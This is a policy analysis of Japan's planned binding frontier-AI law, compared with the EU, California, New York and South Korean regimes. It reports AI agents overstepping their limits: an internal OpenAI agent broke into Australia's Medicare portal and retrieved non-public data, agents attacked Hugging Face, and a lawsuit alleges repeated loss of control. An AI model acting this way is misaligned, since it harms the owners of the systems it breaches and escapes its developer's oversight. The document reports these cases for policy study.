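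The bill might still not cover a dangerous ability that a developer's testers find a month before release. There would be no incident to report, because the model would not have harmed anyone. Nobody in Japan would be using it yet, although the developer's existing services might already bring the company under the law. Officials could ask about the new model only if they had reason to suspect a danger. In mid-November the group was still working out how to treat research, development and the supply of services, so the final bill may close this gap.

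Someone also has to judge whether a safeguard is inadequate. The group wanted the law to expand J-AISI's role, and Faisal reports that the institute would assess models' performance and the quality of their safeguards. At its present size, J-AISI could not examine many models properly. If it cannot find a weakness, officials will have no basis for a recommendation, and the penalty will never apply.

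### The reported fines, prison terms and inspections

Faisal, writing for the technology site Paktechstan, reports fines of up to ¥100 million for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. The government could also punish false reports and name companies that ignore a recommendation or an order.

These details remain unconfirmed. The working group's outline of 18 November did not specify the type of penalty or its maximum. Jiji's report on the bill and the relayed Kyodo report mention penalties but no amounts, prison terms or inspections. Faisal may have drawn on details from 27 November that the wire reports left out, but he gives no source for the figures.

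If the figures are right, the maximum fine would be trivial for OpenAI, and the other powers would matter more. Inspectors who visit a sales office in Tokyo might find contracts and correspondence, but the model and its test records are probably in the United States. A prison term is a serious threat to a manager in Japan, but that manager is unlikely to have decided when to release the model. It is a much weaker threat to an executive who stays in California, though it could still have some effect if local managers urged head office to comply. A clear power to name companies would remove the current doubt about whether officials can do so.

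### What the companies told the working group

The Cabinet Office asked the companies how they saw the risks of AI, what they were doing about them, and which rules they thought were necessary. It heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It withheld the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI, so the public cannot read the evidence of one of the two companies the drafters apparently had in mind.

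Anthropic went furthest in supporting legislation. It called voluntary efforts "insufficient" and suggested legally requiring only the developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also asked for one evaluation and one report to be valid in several countries. This would save Anthropic money and help Japan, because J-AISI cannot repeat every test that a larger institute has done. But Japan would need to add tests in Japanese before relying on a foreign evaluation, since safeguards can be weaker in some languages.

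Besides opposing rigid rules and duties before release, Google wanted any incident reports to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Avoiding duplication is reasonable, since a security team in the middle of an attack should not have to report it twice in different formats. Limiting reports to actual damage in Japan is riskier, because if a model helped attackers shut down a power company in South Korea, or nearly shut one down in Osaka, Japanese officials might not hear about it until a later attack succeeded in Japan.

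Google also wanted the same safety standards for every company, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights. Anthropic's preference for a narrow group would spare startups, while Google's approach would cover dangerous models made by small companies. A threshold based on capability could give both companies much of what they want, provided it also applied to small companies with very capable models.

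SB Intuitions, a SoftBank group company, accepted that the state might require reports but wanted them limited to what their purpose required, with care for trade secrets. Its main concern was that the law might burden domestic companies without reaching foreign ones. This concern is partly commercial, since the company has much larger foreign competitors, but it is also a sound point about safety, because rules that only domestic developers obey would miss nearly all frontier models.

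The group accepted much of what these companies wanted. It promised to align the duties with foreign law, avoid duplicate procedures, protect confidential technology and include foreign services. But it did not adopt Google's narrow view of when the government needs information, because it wanted officials to be able to act when serious harm was only a possibility. Google's objection to duties before release will be difficult to satisfy in full, because if a developer waits until after release to train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, the model will answer them in the meantime.

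### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

In a report of 11 November, relayed by IT之家, Kyodo described protecting Japanese users as an unsolved problem if the rules extend to American model developers. It also reported that the government wanted a way to deal with companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

Officials could send an order to the Japanese subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a developer without an office in Japan could ignore one. Japan might then block the developer's service or forbid Japanese companies to pay for it, but the published list of powers includes neither. Faisal names the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies that the law could cover. If DeepSeek defied an order, Japan would probably need help from the Chinese government or from companies that host DeepSeek's models.

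Open-weight models are harder still, because a company can run one on its own computers without dealing with the developer, who may be anonymous.

The group's reasoning about companies that build on someone else's model suggests a partial solution. A Japanese company that offers a service based on an anonymous model could not rely on an upstream provider to make it safe, so the government could treat that company as the responsible provider. This would protect the public from careless commercial services, but not from an attacker who downloads the same model and runs it privately. Criminal law would still apply to the attacker, but officials would have nobody they could order to restore the safeguards.

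### What stays voluntary

The group did not want to regulate AI development or use as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both. The AI Guidelines for Business therefore continue. MIC's advisers started work on the next version on 30 October, two days after the working group's first meeting. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), officials proposed that the planned advice on permissions and emergency stops cover robots as well as software agents.

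In other areas, the government is working to remove rules. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports that a government council is looking for regulations that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to finish its recommendations around May 2027. Ziegler's *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules are under review. A hospital could therefore find it easier to use AI in the same year that the developer of its model becomes subject to a legal safety duty.

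### The case that soft law failed

Japan may have turned to law because it tried voluntary oversight of frontier AI and found that it did not work. This explanation holds only if the government really relied on voluntary cooperation, gave it a fair trial, and saw the need for legal compulsion in companies' behaviour rather than in something else.

The government relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In December 2024, Jiji Press reported that government advisers wanted a law letting officials ask companies in Japan and abroad for information, so that investigations and advice would be effective. Parliament passed the law without a penalty. The plan included foreign developers from the start, so their cooperation is a fair test of it.

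It is less certain whether the voluntary approach had a fair trial. The AI Promotion Act had been in full effect for little more than a year when the working group first met, and Yoshinaga attributes Japanese companies' compliance to relationships that take decades to build. On the other hand, frontier developers release several models a year, so a method that needs decades to become effective is poorly suited to overseeing them.

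The unsuccessful Article 16 inquiries are strong evidence that a voluntary system could not guarantee that the government would get information. There is little evidence that the system otherwise failed. The inquiries do not show how frontier developers would have responded to a request to delay a release, and Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated with Japan in other ways.

Foreign law may also explain the change. The group pointed out that California and the EU already impose duties on developers. A company that has to write a safety report for California can meet a similar Japanese duty with little extra work, so Japan has less reason to fear driving it away. Japan might have moved towards binding duties for this reason even if every company had answered every inquiry.

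### The case that agile governance worked

Defenders of the Japanese model can describe the same events as a success. In their account, the government started with light rules, watched what happened and added law only where voluntary effort fell short.

There is good evidence that officials had always kept the option of binding duties open and did not invent it in 2026 to excuse a failure. In May 2024 a Cabinet Office paper proposed considering whether a law should supplement soft law for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. It suggested that a body run jointly by the state and the private sector might apply the rules. According to a summary of their report, the 2025 advisers recommended continuing to study the legal system with future risks in mind. Parliament also put a review clause in the act.

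The same history also weakens the defence. Three members of the 2026 working group, Ikegai and the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada, had helped write the ruling party's February 2024 draft on the legal governance of frontier models. The government had this draft before it chose a law without penalties, and it did not outline binding duties until 33 months after the draft. The advisers' own principle was to legislate where voluntary effort *could not be expected* to work, which means judging in advance rather than waiting for refusals. A defender can reply that waiting let officials target the duties more precisely, because the dangers had become clearer and there were foreign laws to compare.

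A more serious weakness is that the government never decided beforehand what result would lead it to legislate. An agile cycle needs a goal to evaluate against, such as answers to nine out of ten inquiries within a month. Without one, supporters can call the system a success now that the law is changing, but they could also have called it a success if the law had stayed the same, by saying that voluntary effort was sufficient. The speed of the change does count in their favour, since many legislatures take longer than eighteen months to admit that a new law needs strengthening.

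KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, published nine days before the working group first met. They warned that a law built around promotion might make later regulation harder. The outline of a bill only weeks later suggests that this obstacle was smaller than they feared. However, the group's insistence on indirect penalties and on keeping the promotion policy shows that the law's original aim still limits what Japan will consider. Wang and Yokoyama also expected annual revisions of the AI Basic Plan to allow adjustments without reopening the law, but the government has had to reopen it to introduce binding duties.

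### Before or after serious harm

Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare events with very large effects. Timing therefore matters for both accounts, because trial and error is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, but safeguards against an AI-assisted biological attack need to be in place before the first one happens.

By that standard Japan acted early. The working group wrote that concern about serious harm had grown since the start of 2026, and it cited no AI-assisted disaster in Japan. But Jiji reported that cyberattacks using AI were increasing, and in September Anthropic had published cases of misuse of Claude, including one in which Russian intelligence broke into more than 20 organisations. The government was responding to existing attacks as well as worse ones it feared. The duties do not yet exist, so Japan could still suffer a major attack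 before they take effect.

The two accounts lead to different expectations. If soft law failed because companies had no reason to cooperate, those that ignored Article 16 inquiries should start answering once refusal carries a penalty. The government should also meet similar refusals in areas it has left voluntary, and face pressure to legislate there too. If agile governance is working, the law should stay narrow, and officials should revise the capability threshold as models change and drop duties that prove useless as readily as they add new ones.

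If companies still refuse to provide information after the law takes effect, that would weaken both accounts, because it would suggest that the main obstacle was Japan's limited reach abroad and not the lack of a penalty. Parliament could check this by requiring the government to publish each year how many demands for information it made and how many companies answered.

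## How binding regimes compare with Japan's

The working group cited California and the EU in its case for binding duties, and officials gave its members a comparison of foreign laws at their second meeting. The laws in California, the EU, New York and South Korea provide only a little evidence so far of what frontier developers do when a government can compel them, because the oldest duties took effect in August 2025 and New York's do not begin until 1 January 2027.

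### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also protect these models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

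A developer whose model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Combining a threshold with case-by-case decisions would settle much of the disagreement in the Japanese working group over whether to count computation or measure abilities. A company can use the threshold to learn early on that the law probably applies to it, and officials can correct the classification once they know more about the model.

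The act does not specify how a developer should carry out these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, to send the AI Office a report on a new model before releasing it, and usually to let independent outsiders evaluate the model. It also agrees to make its first report of an incident within a set time of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

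Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the act and show the Commission by other means that it complies.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the comparison given to the Japanese working group listed the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

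### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

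A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

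SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. In the power company example, a tester who found the dangerous ability before release would have some legal protection for reporting it if managers ignored it.

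In California, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to the California law. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

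### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law came into force on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet further conditions set by the government. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in Korea whom officials can contact.

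Korea's law is the closest to what Japan is planning. The minister can investigate a developer and order it to correct or stop a violation. A developer that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is an indirect and very small penalty.

The table sets these laws beside Japan's. The Japanese fine is the figure that Faisal reported, which remains unconfirmed.

| Regime | Models covered | Main duties | Incident deadline | Authority | Maximum penalty | Developers abroad |
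|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | From 10²⁵ operations, or by designation | Test models, reduce risks, secure models, report incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Covered if on the EU market; must appoint a representative |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on releases and incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation | No exemption, but no duty to appoint a representative |
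| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶, large developers | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Covered if they operate in New York |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | From 10²⁶, with further conditions | Manage risks, monitor incidents, submit results | None fixed in the act | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | Covered if they affect Korean users; large firms appoint a representative |
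| Japan, AI Promotion Act | No threshold | Cooperate with government measures | None | Cabinet Office | None | Same duty as domestic firms |
| Japan, proposed bill | Not decided | Ensure safety, report serious harm, answer demands | Not decided | Not settled; larger role for J-AISI | ¥100 million reported | Covered if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent |

### The Medicare portal breach

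In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia had no frontier AI law, so the case shows what a government learns when the developer decides what to report. It is also a fair test of the other regimes because it was a serious warning even though it did little damage.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian magazine Information Age, reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was using an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on 19 June, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved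 public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the magazine describes as billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute nine days after the email.

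Suppose the portal had belonged to a government in each of the other jurisdictions, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Regime | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Latest date for the report | What officials could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | 17 August | Demand documents, evaluate the model, order safeguards or withdrawal |
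| California | Probably not | 27 August if it qualified | Review the report; the attorney general could sue |
| New York | No, because the act was not yet in force | 15 August under the future rules, if it qualified | The same, with higher penalties for repeat violations |
| South Korea | No fixed duty to report a single incident | None | Investigate and order corrections |
| Japan now | No | None | Ask questions and give advice |
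| Japan under the bill | Only if the breach counts as serious harm | Not decided | Demand information, recommend changes, then order them |

It is unclear whether European rules would require a company to report such a break-in. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposed no personal data and left the portal working fits none of these well. The code's five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, and OpenAI has signed the code, but a company could argue that a voluntary code can't widen the act's definition.

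The second difficulty is that the agent was internal. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could rely on these exceptions. The Commission could answer that an agent moving through other people's servers is no longer internal.

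California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach caused no injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause might apply, but the published emails describe an agent that tricked a foreign server, with no mention of it deceiving OpenAI.

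In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the attack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The Medicare breach was similar but much smaller, so California is unlikely to treat it more strictly.

Under Japan's proposed bill, whether OpenAI would have to report an incident like its Medicare breach in Australia depends on how officials define serious harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. If Japan adopted Google's proposal to limit reports to serious damage that has occurred in Japan, OpenAI would not have to report a similar break-in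 at a Japanese ministry. The working group wants to collect information when serious harm might occur, but this would help only after officials had heard about the breach.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have helped less than they might appear to. Of the 83 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email, 54 passed before the company had documented what its agent had done. The EU code's deadline would have brought the email forward by 24 days, to mid-August, but would not have shortened those 54 days. To do that, a law has to make developers monitor their agents while they are running. South Korea's duty to monitor incidents addresses this directly, and SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use, but neither sets a deadline for detecting that an agent has broken into someone's server.

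The breach also shows why it matters who receives a report. OpenAI sent its report through an existing channel for security tips, and it took nine days to reach the people responsible for AI. Google has asked Japan to include AI incidents in its existing system for cyber incidents, which is sensible if that system passes them on to J-AISI at once.

Australia has decided not to rely on such emails again. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Australia and Japan have both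 moved from voluntary arrangements towards binding ones within the same month.

### What the laws have achieved so far

California has the most informative record. In February 2026 a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had violated the state's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance." Another complaint followed in September, after OpenAI released newer models. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

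Neither allegation proves a violation. But an outside group could compare OpenAI's conduct with a published promise that the company is legally required to keep, and could take its findings to an official who can sue. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, the same complaint could at most lead to the company losing a logo.

The Hugging Face attack was a harder test of the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in mid-November, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, press release, 2026).

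The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims, and no court has tested them yet.

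Bonta brought the case under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Under those laws, unlike SB 53, a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53 has so far done less than its supporters hoped, since it produced no report of the state's best-known AI incident and the first page of the complaint does not cite it. Pho reports that SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed. After the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

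According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, Japan can't assume that a legal duty to answer would guarantee full answers, since even a company in the same city as the court didn't give one. But the investigation still produced the figure of more than 80 incidents, and Bonta could go to a judge for the rest. Japanese officials could only record that businesses had failed to cooperate with their inquiries under Article 16.

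Europe's record is shorter because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. For the first year of the duties, it could ask developers to comply but could not fine them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing other parts of the act, on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, by up to 16 months. The proposal did not delay the frontier duties, but it showed that deadlines set in European law can be changed.

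Most leading American developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal is less damaging than its absence from the Hiroshima reports because the act's duties still apply to Meta. However, the Commission has to judge for itself whether Meta's own methods are good enough.

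South Korea promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so its penalties have not yet had a chance to influence companies' behavior. Japan may face the same pressure to delay. If it passed its bill in 2027 and copied the Korean grace period, it could not impose a fine before 2028.

The American state laws also face opposition in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for several years, but in December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026. Congress could override SB 53, however, and by its own terms the law does not apply where federal law takes precedence. Duball reports that the federal government has meanwhile given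 developers a self-regulatory safety framework, which means it was adopting a voluntary approach while Japan was giving one up.

### Where hard law resembles soft law

SB 53 largely adds a penalty to soft law. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on. They therefore made the frameworks compulsory but let the companies decide most of the contents. For instance, a developer must describe its danger thresholds but can choose what they are.

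In the power company example, the developer that accepts a substantial risk of helping attackers could comply with SB 53 as easily as the cautious one. Both would have to publish their approach to setting thresholds and, by the day of release, a summary of their test results, so outsiders could at least object. Either could lower its standards if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have prevented a retreat like Anthropic's in February 2026, even if the abandoned promise had been part of the framework the law requires.

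SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, but only large developers can be fined. A small company with a very capable model therefore faces no penalty for ignoring these duties, much like every business under Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act. Large developers may propose their own schedule for sending internal risk summaries, as long as it is reasonable.

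The European code is part of a binding regime, but it resembles Japan's voluntary guidelines. Independent experts drafted it over many months of consultation with the companies it would cover, and each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. Japan's ministries write their guidelines in much the same way. The difference is that the Commission can reject a signatory's reasoning and order it to do more.

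Supporters of the American laws defend this flexibility with arguments similar to those of METI's study group. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policies but acting late may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws, and from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update its definitions. This is a form of agile governance, but one in which developers are legally required to supply the information needed to revise the rules.

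The guide's contributors know the field well, but some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives the incident reports. Even so, the guide concedes that California needs to be better able to evaluate models and must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher. It scores SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case is some reason to doubt that it is, since the required disclosures did not stop the attack.

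### The four tests applied

The next table applies the tests of information, independent evaluation, correction and reach to the powers each law provides.

| Regime | Information | Independent evaluation | Correction | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Reports before release, incident reports, power to demand documents | The Commission can evaluate a model | Orders up to withdrawal, with large fines | Representative in the EU and a large market |
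| California | Published frameworks and protected employees, but few incidents qualify | No power to test a model | Lawsuits, with small fines under SB 53 | Home of most frontier developers |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar, with faster reports | No general power to test a model | Lawsuits, with slightly larger fines | Developers that do business in the state |
| South Korea | Results sent to the ministry, power to investigate | No compulsory test before release | Orders, with a trivial fine | Local representative and users in Korea |
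| Japan now | Requests that companies can refuse | Only by agreement | Advice | Subsidiaries and commercial interest |
| Japan under the bill | Compulsory answers and incident reports | Larger role for J-AISI, access unclear | Orders with penalties | Foreign services in scope, means of enforcement unclear |

The EU does best on paper in every column except perhaps reach, where California can send an investigator to the developer's head office. But the EU needs skilled people to use its power to evaluate models, and the AI Office's small staff have to cover far more than frontier testing. Britain has a skilled institute but no comparable law behind it.

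When a developer needs to be corrected, whether officials can act before a court has ruled matters more than the size of the fine. SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is not much larger than the fine reported for Japan, and is no more likely to change a decision about a release. The EU and South Korea can both order a developer to stop, but OpenAI would earn back the fine for defying the Korean order in seconds. The Korean order therefore relies on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government, as Japan's guidance does.

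### What Japan gains from other countries' laws

Japan already benefits from these laws, though it has not passed one itself. SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and release reports on their websites, where J-AISI evaluators can read them. The release reports must list the languages a model supports and state how extensively outsiders tested it. Developers also usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a safeguard added to satisfy the European Commission probably protects people in Japan too.

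The benefit is smaller for the information that matters most in an emergency. California's incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that does not name companies. If an AI-assisted attack on a Japanese power company killed 60 people, California could learn within 15 days which model was involved, while the Japanese government would have to wait for the developer or the US government to tell it.

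Foreign legislators also choose thresholds that suit their own purposes. An attack that cost Japanese companies $300 million and injured nobody would matter a great deal to Japan, but it would fall below California's threshold. And if Congress overrode the state laws, Japan would lose disclosures it had come to depend on, with no say in the decision.

The proposed bill would fill some of these gaps by giving Japan its own right to incident reports and answers to its questions. The five items in the working group's outline of 18 November omit two useful provisions from abroad: a duty to appoint a local representative, which the EU and South Korea both impose, and specific protection for employees who report dangers, although Japan has a general whistleblower law.

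The outline also focuses on companies that provide AI services, whereas the agent that broke into Medicare was doing internal research. Yoshinaga has suggested reviving a principle from the guidelines for AI researchers that the ministry published in 2017, which said developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". A binding version would cover internal agents as well as products.

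Japan could get some of the information it needs by requiring each developer to send it a copy of every incident report and risk assessment it files in California or the EU, on the same day. This would add little work for developers, and Japan would no longer need another government's permission to see the reports. Japan still wouldn't receive reports of incidents that fall below both foreign thresholds, so it would need its own definition of a reportable incident to cover attacks like the one on Medicare.
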